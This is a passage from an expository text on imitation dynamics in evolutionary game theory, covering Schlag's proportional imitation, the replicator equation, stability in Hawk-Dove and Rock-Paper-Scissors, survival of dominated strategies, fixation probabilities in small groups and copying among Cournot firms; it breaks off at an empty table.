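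Sometimes the choice between realised and expected payoffs makes no difference. Loginov proves that copying whoever did better gives the replicator equation, up to a constant factor in speed, in any game with only two possible payoffs, such as winning and losing, because all payoff differences are then the same size. The Hawk-Dove game has four payoffs, but the choice makes no difference there either. A Hawk that met a Dove earned 2, more than any Dove, and a Hawk that met a Hawk earned -1, less than any Dove. Copying whoever did better therefore gives x(1 - x)(1 - 2x), the same equation as before.

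Fontanari mentions a majority-vote game in which all players have the same expected payoff, although some win and others lose in each round. People who compared expected payoffs would never have a reason to switch, while people who compared outcomes would keep switching.

### Why proportional copying is special

Schlag derived proportional imitation by asking what rule a person with very little information should adopt.

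As described earlier, people choose in rounds and remember only their own latest result and that of one other person. Payoffs lie between two known limits. A person cannot tell one such situation from another, so she must use the same rule in all of them. She joins the population by replacing a random member and adopting that member's last choice. She wants a rule that never lowers her expected payoff from one round to the next, whatever the options pay. Schlag calls such a rule "improving" and shows that a rule is improving exactly when the population's average expected payoff would never fall if everybody used it.

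The first consequence is that she should only imitate. An option she has not just seen might be the worst of all, while the ones in use might be equally good, in which case trying it would lower her expected payoff. This holds even if she and the person she observed used the same option and both got the lowest possible payoff, because the option may still be better than the rest and they may have been unlucky.

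When two people use different options and observe each other, the one whose option has the higher expected payoff must not be more likely to switch than the other. Otherwise, a population using only these two options would get lower payoffs on average.

But nobody observes expected payoffs. In the earlier example, the safe option pays 0.5 and the risky one pays 0.6 or -1. If the chance of -1 is below 1/16, the risky option is better on average, and if it is above 1/16, the safe one is. The net movement between them must change direction at 1/16, and since it varies smoothly with the chance of a loss, it must be zero there. At 1/16, there are fifteen gains of 0.1 for every loss of 1.5, so the net response to a difference of 1.5 must be exactly fifteen times the net response to a difference of 0.1. "Copy whoever did better" fails this test because its response is the same for both differences.

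Nothing is special about these numbers. The same construction works for any safe payoff between two risky ones, so the net response must always be proportional to the difference:

(probability that i copies j) - (probability that j copies i) = σ × (payoff of j - payoff of i)

Here σ is a constant for each pair of options. It cannot exceed 1/w, because the left side would then be above 1 at the largest possible difference. The larger σ is, the faster people improve. If σ is the same for every pair and people meet at random in a large population, the average payoff rises each round by σ times the variance of expected payoffs across the population. In the original example, with half the people on each option, the average starts at 0.31 and rises by about 0.023 in the first round.

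Proportional imitation, dissatisfaction and copying the successful all reach the maximum of 1/w. Schlag chooses proportional imitation from all the rules that reach it. It is the only one under which nobody copies a person who did worse, and it involves the least switching. It also makes the average payoff of a finite population vary least. Dissatisfaction has the advantage of being the only rule that reaches the maximum while ignoring the other person's payoff.

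### How much the argument assumes

The guarantee depends on knowing the limits on payoffs. If payoffs could be arbitrarily large, σ would have to be zero, leaving only rules that never change the average, such as never switching. The wider the limits, the more weakly a cautious copier must respond. If the risky option could lose 1,600 instead of 1, the response would have to be about a thousand times weaker, even if such a loss never happened. A copier who assumes limits that are too narrow loses the guarantee.

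The guarantee also applies only to a person who doesn't know which option she will start with. Under proportional imitation, a safe user in the example has a 4.4% chance of copying a risky one, which lowers her expected payoff by 0.38. Risky users gain more than safe users lose, so a newcomer who could be either expects to benefit. This holds only if observation is symmetric, meaning that each person is as likely to observe another as to be observed by them. Neighbours who watch each other satisfy this condition, but a celebrity with thousands of followers does not. If safe users all watch one famous risk-taker, they will drift towards the risky option, with no equal flow in the other direction.

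The proof also assumes that everyone faces the same problem, so that a neighbour's result is a fair sample of what the copier would get. A farmer with poor soil who copies the crop of a neighbour with good soil learns what the crop earns there, which may be a poor guide to what it would earn in her own field. No way of weighing payoff differences can correct this bias.

In a game, payoffs change as people switch strategies, so the average payoff is no longer guaranteed to rise. A Hawk-Dove population that starts with 20% Hawks and copies proportionally ends with 50%, and its average payoff falls from 0.92 to 0.5. Schlag extends his result to games between two populations, but with a weaker requirement: the rule must raise the average payoff in one population, assuming the other does not change its behaviour.

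The most debatable premise is that a rule should do no harm in any conceivable situation. Schlag points out that "copy whoever did better" works well if luck affects every option in the same way, for example when each option's payoff is its mean plus or minus the same random amount. Someone who mostly expects such situations could reasonably prefer this rule, since it works faster when payoff differences are small. It is also the best rule when people can observe expected payoffs, though Schlag finds that assumption hard to justify. To defend the strict requirement, he cites his work with Björnerstedt on competition between rules, which shows that if a rule isn't improving, there is some situation in which its users do worse than a few newcomers who stick to the better option.

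Real people also depart from the first conclusion. In an experiment by Malawski that Schlag discusses, more than 30% of players switched to actions other than the one they had just observed. A later informal look at the data by Malawski and Schlag suggested that payoff differences influenced switching. In *Imitation* (2003), Apesteguia, Huck and Oechssler found in a laboratory that people were more likely to copy a more successful strategy when the payoff difference was larger. This fits proportional copying better than "copy whoever did better", though it does not establish that the relationship is linear.

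### Two people to learn from

Under "copy the best", a person sees two others and adopts the strategy that earned the highest payoff among the three. In the example, a safe user who sees two risky users switches unless both were unlucky, so the probability of switching is 0.91, compared with 0.7 after seeing one risky user. When half the population uses each option, the net movement to the worse option is more than twice as fast as with one observation. The example does not cover small markets, where people copy their direct competitors.

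Schlag (1996), in *Which one should I imitate?*, shows that "copy the best" also fails in the opposite case, where the risky option usually loses but has the higher average payoff, and people abandon it. Copying the strategy with the best average among the observed payoffs fails in the same example.

Schlag also finds that no single rule is best in every situation once people see two others. There is, however, a best way of improving on proportional imitation in all situations. Let payoffs range from 0 to 1, and call the person's own payoff a and the two observed ones b and c. The person copies the one who earned b with probability

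½ (2 - c) [b - a]+

and the one who earned c with probability ½ (2 - b) [c - a]+. Someone who earned 0.2 and sees 0.8 and 0.5 copies the first with probability 0.45 and the second with probability 0.18. If the second person had earned nothing, the first probability would rise to 0.6. A poor result is therefore informative even though nobody copies it.

If everybody follows this rule, the population moves along the path of the replicator equation at a speed of 2 - F̄, compared with 1 for a single observation. The second observation increases the speed most when the population's average payoff is low, and can at most double it.

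Schlag's later article, *Which One Should I Imitate?* (1999), selects among rules that eventually lead an infinite population to the option with the highest expected payoff. The optimal behaviour requires people to sometimes copy the second most successful person they see, though they are more likely to copy the most successful. Apesteguia and colleagues describe two rules that Schlag singled out there, "double imitation" and "sequential proportional observation". People following the second rule sometimes switch to a strategy whose average payoff in the sample is lower than that of their own, which never happens under the first.

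## Where imitation settles, where it cycles, and which strategies die out

Under the replicator equation, a population stops changing when every strategy in use earns the same payoff, whatever the unused strategies would earn. Sandholm calls such a state a restricted equilibrium, because it would be a Nash equilibrium if only the strategies in use were available. The Fermi rule, copying the successful, and most other copying rules have the same rest points, as long as people compare expected payoffs.

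Every Nash equilibrium is a restricted equilibrium, but some restricted equilibria are not Nash equilibria. A population in which everyone uses the same strategy, such as all Doves, is always at rest because there is no other strategy to copy. The Hawk-Dove game has rest points at no Hawks, half Hawks and all Hawks, but only half Hawks is a Nash equilibrium. Zino, Como and Fagnani (2017) point out in *On imitation dynamics in potential population games* that at any rest point that is not a Nash equilibrium, nobody uses the strategy that would earn the highest payoff.

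These extra rest points are unstable. If a few Hawks join a population of Doves, each Hawk earns about 2 while the Doves earn 1, and the number of Hawks grows by nearly 100% per unit of time. At every restricted equilibrium that is not a Nash equilibrium, some unused strategy would likewise earn more than the average, so its share grows once anyone uses it. A population that starts with all strategies present therefore cannot converge to such a state.

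A population can stay near an unstable rest point for a long time, because rare strategies spread slowly by copying. If one player in a million starts as a Hawk, the share of Hawks under the replicator equation takes 13 units of time to reach 20%. It stays below 1% for the first nine, and an observer during that time would probably conclude that the population had settled.

People who sometimes try strategies that nobody around them uses do not get stuck. In 1984 the traffic researcher M. J. Smith proposed a rule of this kind for drivers choosing routes. When a person's clock rings, they pick another strategy at random from a list of all strategies and, if its payoff is higher, switch to it with probability proportional to the difference. The rule differs from pairwise proportional imitation only in drawing the candidate from a list instead of from another person. In the Hawk-Dove game, when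 the Hawk share x is below one half, it then grows at rate (1 - x)(1 - 2x) instead of x(1 - x)(1 - 2x). With no Hawks, the rate is 1 instead of the 0 that copying gives, and the Hawk share rises from 0 to 20% in 0.29 units of time.

The rest points of the Smith dynamic are exactly the Nash equilibria. Sandholm shows that the same is true if people use the list of strategies only some of the time and otherwise copy. Populations get stuck at states that are not Nash equilibria only when people do nothing but copy. If one revision in a hundred uses the list, a population that starts without Hawks reaches 20% Hawks in about 3.8 units of time.

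### Three kinds of two-strategy game

With two strategies, the population state moves along a line, and the sign of the payoff difference gives the direction. Suppose a user of the first strategy earns a against another user of it and b against a user of the second, while a user of the second strategy earns c and d respectively. Then

F_1 - F_2 = (a - c)x + (b - d)(1 - x)

and there are three main cases:

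| Class | Condition | Example (a, b, c, d) | Where copying leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | One strategy pays more at every x | Prisoner's Dilemma (3, 0, 5, 1) | Everybody uses the better-paying strategy |
| Coexistence | a < c and b > d | Hawk-Dove (-1, 2, 0, 1) | A mixture of both |
| Coordination | a > c and b < d | Two competing standards (1, 0, 0, 2) | Everybody uses the same strategy; which one depends on the start |

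In the last two classes, the two strategies earn the same payoff at x = (d - b)/(a - c + d - b), which is one half for Hawk-Dove and two thirds for the coordination example. The population moves towards this point in a coexistence game and away from it in a coordination game. If 60% start with the first standard, everybody ends up with the second and earns 2. If 70% start with it, everybody ends up with the first and earns 1. Copying cannot then move the population to the better standard, because a person who switched alone would earn nothing.

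In the Prisoner's Dilemma, let x be the share of cooperators. Defecting has a payoff 1 + x higher than cooperating, so even a population that starts with 99% cooperators ends up with none, and the average payoff falls from nearly 3 to 1. The vaccine game belongs to the coexistence class, although its payoffs are not linear.

These results hold only if few people reconsider at any moment. If everyone instead uses the Fermi rule to reconsider at the same time, once per period, the equilibrium of the Hawk-Dove game becomes unstable when K exceeds 8. With K = 10, the population ends up alternating between about 42% and 58% Hawks. *The emergence of chaos in population game dynamics induced by comparisons* (2024) proves that copying in such steps can lead to chaos, meaning irregular movement that never repeats, even in games with only two strategies.

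### Evolutionarily stable states

With three or more strategies, a population can move in many directions, and the payoffs no longer determine its path. It helps to have a test that identifies stable states without solving the equation. Maynard Smith and Price asked whether a strategy can resist invaders. The corresponding test for population states compares two averages. A state x* is evolutionarily stable if, for every other state y near it,

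Σ_i x*_i F_i(y) > Σ_i y_i F_i(y)

The right side is the average payoff in a population at y. The left side is the average payoff of a few newcomers to that population who use the strategies in the proportions of x*. If the newcomers always do better, x* is evolutionarily stable.

In the Hawk-Dove game with 20% Hawks, newcomers who are half Hawks and half Doves earn 1.1 on average, while the population earns 0.92. When the share of Hawks is x, the newcomers' advantage is 2(½ - x)². This is positive except at the equilibrium, x = ½, so half Hawks is evolutionarily stable. In the coordination game above, newcomers in the proportions of the mixed equilibrium have a disadvantage of 3(x - ⅔)², so that equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium but not evolutionarily stable.

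Nobody in these models acts as a group, so the average payoff of a group of newcomers has no direct meaning. Sandholm values the test only because it guarantees stability. The proof for the replicator equation uses a measure of how far the population is from x*:

H(x) = Σ_i x*_i log(x*_i / x_i)

where log is the natural logarithm and the sum covers the strategies in use at x*. H is zero when x = x* and positive everywhere else. As the population moves, each term changes at the rate -x*_i (dx_i/dt)/x_i. The replicator equation says that (dx_i/dt)/x_i equals F_i - F̄, so

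dH/dt = -Σ_i x*_i (F_i - F̄) = -(Σ_i x*_i F_i - F̄)

The last bracket is the newcomers' advantage. It is positive near an evolutionarily stable state x*, so H keeps falling and the population approaches x*. In the Hawk-Dove example, H starts at 0.223 with 20% Hawks and initially falls at a rate of 0.18 (1.1 − 0.92). It is 0.094 after one unit of time and 0.002 after five. If the population lacks a strategy that x* includes, H is infinite and the argument does not apply, because copying cannot bring the strategy back.

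Other copying rules do not produce this cancellation, but Sandholm reports a result by Cressman that, except in borderline cases, the rules differ only in speed in how they move the population near a given restricted equilibrium. An evolutionarily stable state therefore attracts nearby populations under typical copying rules too, provided it passes a slightly stricter version of the test. Among other things, this version requires that unused strategies would earn strictly less than those in use.

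Suppose a strategy is the only best reply to itself. Loginov proves that if nearly everybody uses it, the population will converge to it completely, even when people simply copy whoever got the higher realised payoff. A share above 1/√2, or about 71%, is always enough. Above that share, when a user of the strategy compares payoffs with a user of another one, there is a better than even chance that both have just played against the common strategy, in which case its user did better.

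### Games in which copying climbs a hill

The guarantee so far covers only populations that start close to a stable state, but in potential games any population that starts with all strategies present reaches the Nash equilibria. A potential game has a single function f of the population state whose slope, in the direction of a switch from strategy i to strategy j, equals the payoff difference F_j - F_i. Every switch to a strategy with a higher payoff therefore raises f.

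Every two-strategy game has such a function. For Hawk-Dove it is f = x - x², with slope 1 - 2x and a peak at x = 1/2. In a population that starts with 20% Hawks, f rises from 0.16 to 0.25 while the average payoff falls, so a rising potential does not mean that players become better off. They do become better off in games where two players who meet always receive the same payoff, because the potential is then half the average payoff.

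Most games with three or more strategies have no potential function. A potential function exists if adding a user of strategy i changes the payoff of j by the same amount as adding a user of j changes the payoff of i. Route choice satisfies this condition because two routes affect each other only through the stretches of road they share.

Zino and colleagues prove convergence for a broad class of copying rules. They require only that, between any two strategies, more people switch to the one with the higher payoff than switch the other way. Responses may be strong for one pair of strategies and weak for another, which earlier theorems did not allow.

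The first half of their proof uses the fact that copying, on balance, moves people towards higher payoffs, so f rises until the population approaches a restricted equilibrium. Earlier work had shown that restricted equilibria that are not Nash equilibria are unstable, but a population could still keep passing close to one. Zino and colleagues show that f is strictly higher everywhere near such an equilibrium than at the equilibrium itself, as long as somebody uses one of the strategies that would have the highest payoff there. Since f never falls, a population that has reached a higher value of f cannot return to that equilibrium.

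If some strategies are missing at the start, the population converges to the Nash equilibria of the game without them. *Imitation dynamics in population games on community networks* (2020) extends the result to communities whose members also copy people from other communities.

The theorem does not determine which Nash equilibrium the population will reach. In one game with three strategies, people who match earn 1, 2 or 3, depending on the strategy, and people who do not match earn nothing. The potential is ½(x_1² + 2x_2² + 3x_3²), and there are seven Nash equilibria: the three uniform populations and four mixtures. The uniform populations are the only peaks of the potential and the only stable equilibria. A population that starts evenly split ends with everybody earning 3, but one that starts with 90% playing the first strategy ends with everybody earning 1.

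### Rock-Paper-Scissors

Rock beats Scissors, Scissors beats Paper and Paper beats Rock. Let the payoff be w for a win, -l for a loss and 0 for a draw. Rock's payoff is then F_R = w x_S - l x_P, and the other two payoffs follow the same pattern. In the only Nash equilibrium, one third of the population plays each strategy. The three populations in which everyone plays the same strategy are also rest points.

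Putting x* = (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) into the formula for dH/dt gives

dH/dt = -½(w - l) [(x_R - ⅓)² + (x_P - ⅓)² + (x_S - ⅓)²]

The square bracket is positive everywhere except at the equilibrium, so the outcome depends only on whether a win adds more to a player's payoff than a loss subtracts.

If w = l, H never changes, so the product x_R x_P x_S stays constant. The population follows a closed orbit without spiraling toward or away from the equilibrium. If it starts with 50% Rock and 25% each of the others, every strategy's share swings between 50% and about 19%. Small orbits take about 10.9 units of time when w = l = 1. Each strategy's share averages one third over a full orbit, so a survey that recorded only averages would make the population seem to be at equilibrium.

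If w > l, H falls and the population spirals in to the equilibrium, which is evolutionarily stable in this case.

If w < l, the population spirals outwards towards the edges, where one strategy is nearly extinct. It passes from almost all Rock to almost all Paper to almost all Scissors and back, and it leaves each of these states slowly because they are close to rest points. While nearly everybody uses Rock, Paper grows at the rate w and Scissors shrinks at the rate l. If this phase lasts T units of time, the share of Scissors is multiplied by e^(-lT). Scissors must then grow back at the rate w during the Paper phase, which takes lT/w. With w = 1 and l = 2, each phase therefore lasts twice as long as the one before. After a Rock phase of 10 units, only about two people in a billion use Scissors, so in a real population the cycle would end when chance removed the last of them.

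*Cyclic dominance in a two-person Rock-Scissors-Paper game* (2016) notes that this game has no isolated cycles when one population plays it, and that unless w = l, the population goes either to the equilibrium or to the edges. According to Sandholm, the Smith dynamic, in which people choose from a list instead of imitating others, leads to the equilibrium when w = l. When w < l, it settles into a cycle of a particular size, in which all three strategies remain in use.

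Endless cycling is common in games with more players. In Mismatching Pennies, three players each choose heads or tails. The first wants to differ from the second, the second from the third, and the third from the first. If three populations play this game, the replicator equation takes almost every starting point to a cycle through six combinations of choices. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) shows how to find such cycles using a graph. The graph has an arrow from each combination of choices to every other one that a single player could reach by switching to something better. Any cycle of arrows that has no arrow leading out of it is stable under the replicator equation.

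With four strategies in a single population, the path can also be chaotic. In an example from Sandholm, the equilibrium has one quarter of the population playing each strategy. The population starts within one percentage point of this equilibrium and spirals outwards. The share playing the third strategy exceeds 60% on some circuits and stays below 40% on others, in an order that is hard to predict.

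### Games that punish crowding

Rock-Paper-Scissors with w > l belongs to a class called contractive games. Their payoffs satisfy

Σ_i (x_i - y_i)(F_i(x) - F_i(y)) ≤ 0

for any two population states x and y. When people move from one strategy to another, the strategy they leave improves relative to the one they join. If the left side is zero only when x and y are the same state, the game is strictly contractive and has a single Nash equilibrium, as *Passivity, No-Regret, and Convergent Learning in Contractive Games* (2025) notes. Hawk-Dove is another example.

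In a strictly contractive game, the newcomers' advantage is positive at every state, not just near the equilibrium. If all the equilibrium's strategies are present at the start, H therefore keeps falling and the replicator equation leads to the equilibrium. Sandholm wrote in 2015 that it was unknown whether other copying rules also converge in all contractive games.

No convergence theorem for strictly contractive games can cover every copying rule. Rock-Paper-Scissors with a win of 1.1 and a loss of 1 is strictly contractive. Suppose people copy someone who earns F with probability 1 - e^(-F)/3. That probability is 0.89 for a payoff of 1.1, 0.67 for 0 and 0.09 for -1. While nearly everybody uses Rock, Paper grows at the rate 0.89 - 0.67 = 0.22 and Scissors shrinks at the rate 0.67 - 0.09 = 0.58. As in the game with heavy losses, each strategy stays dominant longer than the one before it,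 here by a factor of about 2.6. A population that starts near the equilibrium converges to it, but one that starts near the edges stays there.

The Fermi rule does not fail in this way, because it responds to the payoff difference, which is larger between Paper and Rock than between Rock and Scissors. Whether it converges from everywhere in every contractive game appears to be unknown. Recent papers on such games have mostly studied other dynamics, such as the extensions of the replicator equation in *Convergence of Payoff-Based Higher-Order Replicator Dynamics in Contractive Games* (2026). For people who choose from a list, *Population Games With Erlang Clocks* (2022) notes that a strictly contractive game does not ensure stability by itself. It does if the chance of switching depends on the payoff difference in the same way whatever strategy a person now uses, as under Smith's rule.

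### Why copying usually eliminates dominated strategies

A dominated strategy earns less than some other strategy whatever the rest of the population does, and the replicator equation eliminates it. If strategy j dominates strategy i, the ratio x_i/x_j changes at the percentage rate F_i - F_j, which is always negative. With a constant payoff difference of 0.1, the ratio falls from 1 to 1/100 in 46 units of time. The dominated strategy disappears even if the population cycles and never settles. The same argument works for any copying rule that gives strategies with higher payoffs higher percentage growth rates. Once a strategy has disappeared, others may become dominated in the smaller game and disappear as well.

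A dominated strategy may spread widely before it disappears. In one of Sandholm's examples, the first strategy always earns 1, the second always earns 2, and the third earns 4 against the second and nothing otherwise. At the start, 99% of the population uses the third strategy, 1% uses the first, and one in a million uses the second. The first strategy earns more than the third and spreads to about 80% of the population before the second, which dominates it, becomes common enough to replace it.

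Elimination is also less certain for a strategy that earns less on average than a mixture of two others in every state, even though no single strategy always beats it. Hofbauer and Weibull (1996), in *Evolutionary Selection against Dominated Strategies*, show that a rule eliminates such a strategy if any mixture that earns more than a strategy also has a higher average growth rate. The replicator equation meets this condition. If a rule does not, and each strategy's growth depends only on its own payoff, the strategy survives in some games.

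### When dominated strategies survive

When people can choose from a list of strategies, a dominated strategy may survive indefinitely. One example is Rock-Paper-Scissors with w = 1 and l = 2 and an added strategy called Twin, which does the same as Scissors but always earns d less. Under the Smith dynamic, the population keeps cycling. When many people use Paper, both Scissors and Twin earn high payoffs, and people who come across Twin on the list adopt it because it earns more than their current strategy. Scissors and Twin are equally likely to come up regardless of how many people use them, so the rarer one gains more users relative to its size. This tends to equalize their shares and offsets Twin's lower payoff. In Sandholm's calculations, Twin's share of the population repeatedly reaches at least 10% when d is at most 0.31, and at least 1% when d is at most 0.66.

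Hofbauer and Sandholm (2011), in *Survival of dominated strategies under evolutionary dynamics*, prove that dominated strategies can survive under a broad class of dynamics, not only Smith's rule. The class includes any dynamic in which behaviour changes smoothly, growth goes with higher payoffs, the population rests only at Nash equilibria, and the best strategy gains users even if nobody uses it yet. For each such dynamic, there is a game in which a dominated strategy survives. This can happen because people judge strategies by their current payoffs, without comparing them across all situations, and because the population never settles. If it did, it would settle at a Nash equilibrium, where nobody uses a dominated strategy.

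*Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics* argues that this apparent contrast between copying and other ways of choosing comes from the copying rules that happened to become standard. Under those rules, each person meets one other person at random, so two strategies with equal payoffs grow at equal rates. The result that dominated strategies die out depends on that equality.

Consider people who would like to hear about something new. If they meet someone who uses their own strategy, they try once more. They copy with a probability proportional to the other person's payoff. Let the first strategy always earn 1 and the second always earn u, which is less than 1. A user of the first strategy considers the second at a rate of x_2(1 + x_1), and a user of the second considers the first at a rate of x_1(1 + x_2). The two flows balance when

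u(1 + x_1) = 1 + x_2

The worse strategy keeps a third of the population if u = 0.8 and a fifth if u = ⅔, and it dies out if u is below one half. It can survive because users of a common strategy mostly meet each other, so they try again more often and are more likely to find someone to copy.

Rules that favour common strategies can have an even stronger effect. Suppose people consider the majority choice among three others, as described earlier, and copy it with a probability proportional to its payoff. With payoffs of 1 and 0.8, the worse strategy takes over the population if more than about 61% use it at the start.

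In these two examples, people sometimes switch to a strategy with a lower payoff than their own. If they copy only those with higher payoffs, a dominated strategy cannot survive in a game with two strategies. *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics* proves that, even then, one can survive in some four-strategy games in which the population cycles. Its share can stay close to one half under rules that favour rare strategies, and close to one under rules that favour common ones. The games in the proof are artificial and the payoff gap is very small, but a dominated strategy also survives in simulations of Rock-Paper-Scissors with a Twin.

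How much this matters depends on how far real copying departs from the standard rules. In the two-strategy example, if only one person in ten tries again after meeting someone with the same strategy, the worse strategy survives only when it earns at least 91% of what the better one does. Small biases in whom people meet can therefore preserve slightly worse strategies, but not much worse ones.

### Shocks that hit everybody at once

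Random effects that hit people independently average out in a large population, but a road closure's effect does not, because it delays everyone who chose that road. *Imitation Dynamics with Payoff Shocks* (Mertikopoulos and Viossat, 2014) adds shared random shocks like this to the payoffs in the replicator equation.

When payoffs are subject to random shocks, a dominated strategy provably still dies out if its payoff gap is always larger than half the sum of the two strategies' shock variances. If the shocks are stronger, the better strategy may fail to spread when it is rare. A share that rises by 20% and then falls by 20% ends up 4% lower, so ups and downs that cancel out on average still make a small share shrink. If this loss is greater than the payoff advantage, the few users of the better strategy tend to disappear.

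Suppose the better of two strategies earns 0.02 more on average and the shocks to each strategy's payoff have a variance of 0.04 per unit of time. Half the sum of the variances is then 0.04, twice the payoff gap. Solving Mertikopoulos and Viossat's equation for this case gives the better strategy an 82% chance of taking over if the population starts evenly split, and a 40% chance if only 10% use it at the start. Otherwise the dominated strategy takes over. When the two strategies earn the same on average, each one's chance of taking over equals its initial share.

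Strong shocks do not destabilise a state in which everybody uses the same strategy and any other would earn strictly less, but they can stabilise other uniform populations that would not be stable without shocks. If people compare what strategies have earned in total over time instead of what they earn at the moment, the shocks average out. They then no longer stabilise these other populations, and dominated strategies die out however strong the shocks are.

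## Small groups: chance, and copying one's own rivals

The equations of the last section describe populations so large that luck averages out and no single person's choice affects anyone else's payoff. Neither is true of an office with ten people or a market with three sellers. In a small group, a better strategy can disappear by chance. One person's success may also lower the others' payoffs, which changes what copying leads to.

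### The chance that a lone newcomer takes over

Suppose 99 people use one strategy, one newcomer uses another, and nobody ever experiments. Under the Fermi rule, people sometimes copy someone who earns less, so the number using the new strategy moves up and down by one at a time. Eventually it reaches 0 or 100, and the group stays uniform from then on. This happens even in games like Hawk-Dove, where the replicator equation predicts a lasting mixture. If people instead compare average payoffs and never copy a lower earner, both strategies can persist, because a strategy that earns more whenever it is rare never loses its last user.

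The fixation probability is the chance that the newcomer's strategy is the one that ends up with everybody. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, derive it step by step. Let φ_j be the chance that the strategy takes over when j of N people use it. At the next change, j either rises or falls by one, so φ_j is a weighted average of φ_{j+1} and φ_{j-1}. Let γ_j be the chance of a fall divided by the chance of a rise. Rearranging gives

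φ_{j+1} - φ_j = γ_j (φ_j - φ_{j-1})

Each additional user therefore adds γ_j times as much to the chance of success as the previous one did. All these additions must sum to 1, since φ_0 = 0 and φ_N = 1, and this fixes the size of the first:

φ_1 = 1 / (1 + γ_1 + γ_1γ_2 + ... + γ_1γ_2⋯γ_{N-1})

If both strategies earn the same, every γ_j equals 1 and the newcomer's chance is 1/N. Under the Fermi rule, γ_j is exp(-K(F_1 - F_2)), where F_1 is the payoff of the new strategy. If the new strategy has the same advantage however many people use it, the sum is a geometric series. With s for K times the advantage, it gives

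φ_1 = (1 - e^(-s)) / (1 - e^(-sN))

Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006) published this formula in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, together with one for payoffs that change as the strategy spreads. Some values:

| Group size | s = -0.1 (newcomer earns less) | s = 0 | s = 0.1 (newcomer earns more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.1% | 10% | 15.1% |
| 100 | 0.0005% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 0.1% | 9.5% |

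In a group of 100 with s = 0.1, a better strategy that starts with one user has about a 9.5% chance of taking over, against 1% for a strategy with no advantage. Each change in its number of users is a rise only 52.5% of the time, so it often dies out while it has one or two users, before its advantage takes effect. If ten people start with it, its chance is 63%. Beyond a certain size, group size hardly affects these chances, because the strategy is most likely to die out in the first few steps. In a group of ten, however, even a strategy that earns less takes over from a single user 6% of the time.

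### Mixtures that outlast the group

Larger groups playing Hawk-Dove take far longer to become uniform. Suppose K = 1 and everybody reconsiders once a day on average. A group of ten that starts with five Hawks becomes uniform after about 31 days on average. A group of 100 that starts near half Hawks takes about 40 billion days on average, or more than 100 million years. In the larger group, the number of Hawks usually stays within about 14 of the middle, because the payoffs favour whichever strategy is rarer. The group becomes uniform only if chance moves that number dozens of steps against the payoffs.

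Such waiting times can grow exponentially with group size, and Traulsen and Hauert report that here the times also grow exponentially with selection intensity. For a group of a few hundred, the replicator equation's prediction of a stable mixture is therefore right for practical purposes, even though one strategy eventually takes over.

*Emergence of polymorphism in stochastic evolutionary games* (2026) finds both kinds of waiting time in one game. Out of three strategies, at least two must lie on the same side of the Nash equilibrium. One of these disappears first, after a time proportional to population size. The remaining two lie on opposite sides, and their mixture lasts for a time that grows exponentially with population size.

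### Rare mistakes and the long run

A group that has become uniform can change again if people occasionally try another strategy by mistake or out of curiosity. *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (2025) uses a common simplification, which treats these trials as very rare. Each new strategy then either takes over or dies out before the next one appears, so the group jumps from one uniform state to another. The fixation probabilities give the chance of each jump and so determine how much time the group spends in each state.

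The two competing standards of the previous section, which pay 2 or 1 to people who match, illustrate this. In a group of 100 with K = 0.1, a lone user of the better standard takes over about 0.43% of the time. This is less than the 1% for a newcomer with no advantage, because the user of the better standard earns nothing at first, when everyone else uses the other one. But a lone user of the worse standard takes over only about 0.003% of the time. If newcomers of both kinds are equally common, the group spends more than 99% of its time with the better standard.

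A state is stochastically stable if the group still spends a noticeable share of its time there in the long run as mistakes become ever rarer. When people copy only those who earn more, counting mistakes identifies these states. A group of 100 leaves the worse standard once 34 people use the better one at once, because the better one then pays more. Leaving the better standard takes 67 simultaneous mistakes. If the chance of a mistake is ε, the two events have probabilities of roughly ε^34 and ε^67. As ε shrinks, the second becomes negligible compared with the first, so only the better standard is stochastically stable.

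But the long run can be very long. Even if each person makes a mistake one time in ten, the chance of 34 or more mistakes at once is about one in 14 billion. The prediction is more convincing where a single mistake is enough, as in a market with a few firms.

### A market with three firms

Three firms sell the same product and each decides how much to produce. The price is 120 minus their total output, and production costs nothing. Economists call this a Cournot market, after the French economist who analysed one in 1838. The table shows what the firms earn:

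| Outputs | Price | Earnings |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 20, 20 | 60 | 1,200 each |
| 30, 30, 30 | 30 | 900 each |
| 40, 30, 30 | 20 | 800, 600, 600 |
| 40, 40, 30 | 10 | 400, 400, 300 |
| 40, 40, 40 | 0 | 0 each |

The firms' combined profit is highest when each produces 20, but any one of them could then earn more by producing more. In the Nash equilibrium each produces 30, because if the other two produce 60 between them, a firm with output q earns q(60 - q), which is largest at q = 30.

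Now suppose that all three produce 30 and one moves to 40, by mistake or as an experiment. Its profit falls by 100, but the extra output lowers the price for everyone, and each rival's profit falls by 300. The firm that moved now earns the most. If its rivals copy the most profitable firm, they move to 40 too, and all three earn nothing.

The firms also stay at 40. If one goes back to 30, the price rises to 10 and that firm earns 300 instead of nothing, but its two rivals, still at 40, earn 400 each. Neither rival copies the firm, and it returns to 40 because they earn more.

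This happens because all firms sell at the same price. When the price is above the cost of producing one more unit, the firm that sells the most earns the most, and when it is below that cost, the firm that sells the least loses the least. Copying therefore pushes output up or down until the price equals that cost. This is the competitive, or Walrasian, outcome, which textbooks usually explain by the presence of so many firms that none can influence the price.

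*The evolution of walrasian behavior* (Vega Redondo, 1996), a working paper that became an influential article in 1997, proved that the competitive output is the only long-run outcome for firms that copy success and rarely experiment. If all firms produce the same amount and it is not the competitive output, one firm's switch to the competitive output is enough to get the others to copy it. Once all firms produce the competitive output, no single firm's switch can lead the others away from it. *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Schipper, 2001) extends the result to other games, including some in which people draw on a common resource or spend money competing for a prize.

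In a large population, an observer can infer from a strategy's success what she would earn by using it. But among three firms, the firm that moved to 40 earned more than its rivals partly because its move reduced their earnings. A rival that copies it will reduce every firm's earnings, including its own.

### Copying someone in the same position elsewhere

The result changes if firms look at other markets. Suppose several identical markets each have firms in three positions, X, Y and Z, and every firm sees only the firms in its own position in the other markets. If all firms produce 30 and one X firm moves to 40, it earns 800, while the other X firms, whose rivals still produce 30, earn 900. None of them copies it, and it has reason to return to 30.

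Firms can, by contrast, move from the competitive outcome to the Nash equilibrium through experiments by one firm at a time. At each step in the sequence below, one firm tries a new output and earns more than its counterparts elsewhere, and they copy it before the next experiment.

| Who tries a new output | Outputs of X, Y, Z | Earnings of that position, before and after |
|---|---|---|
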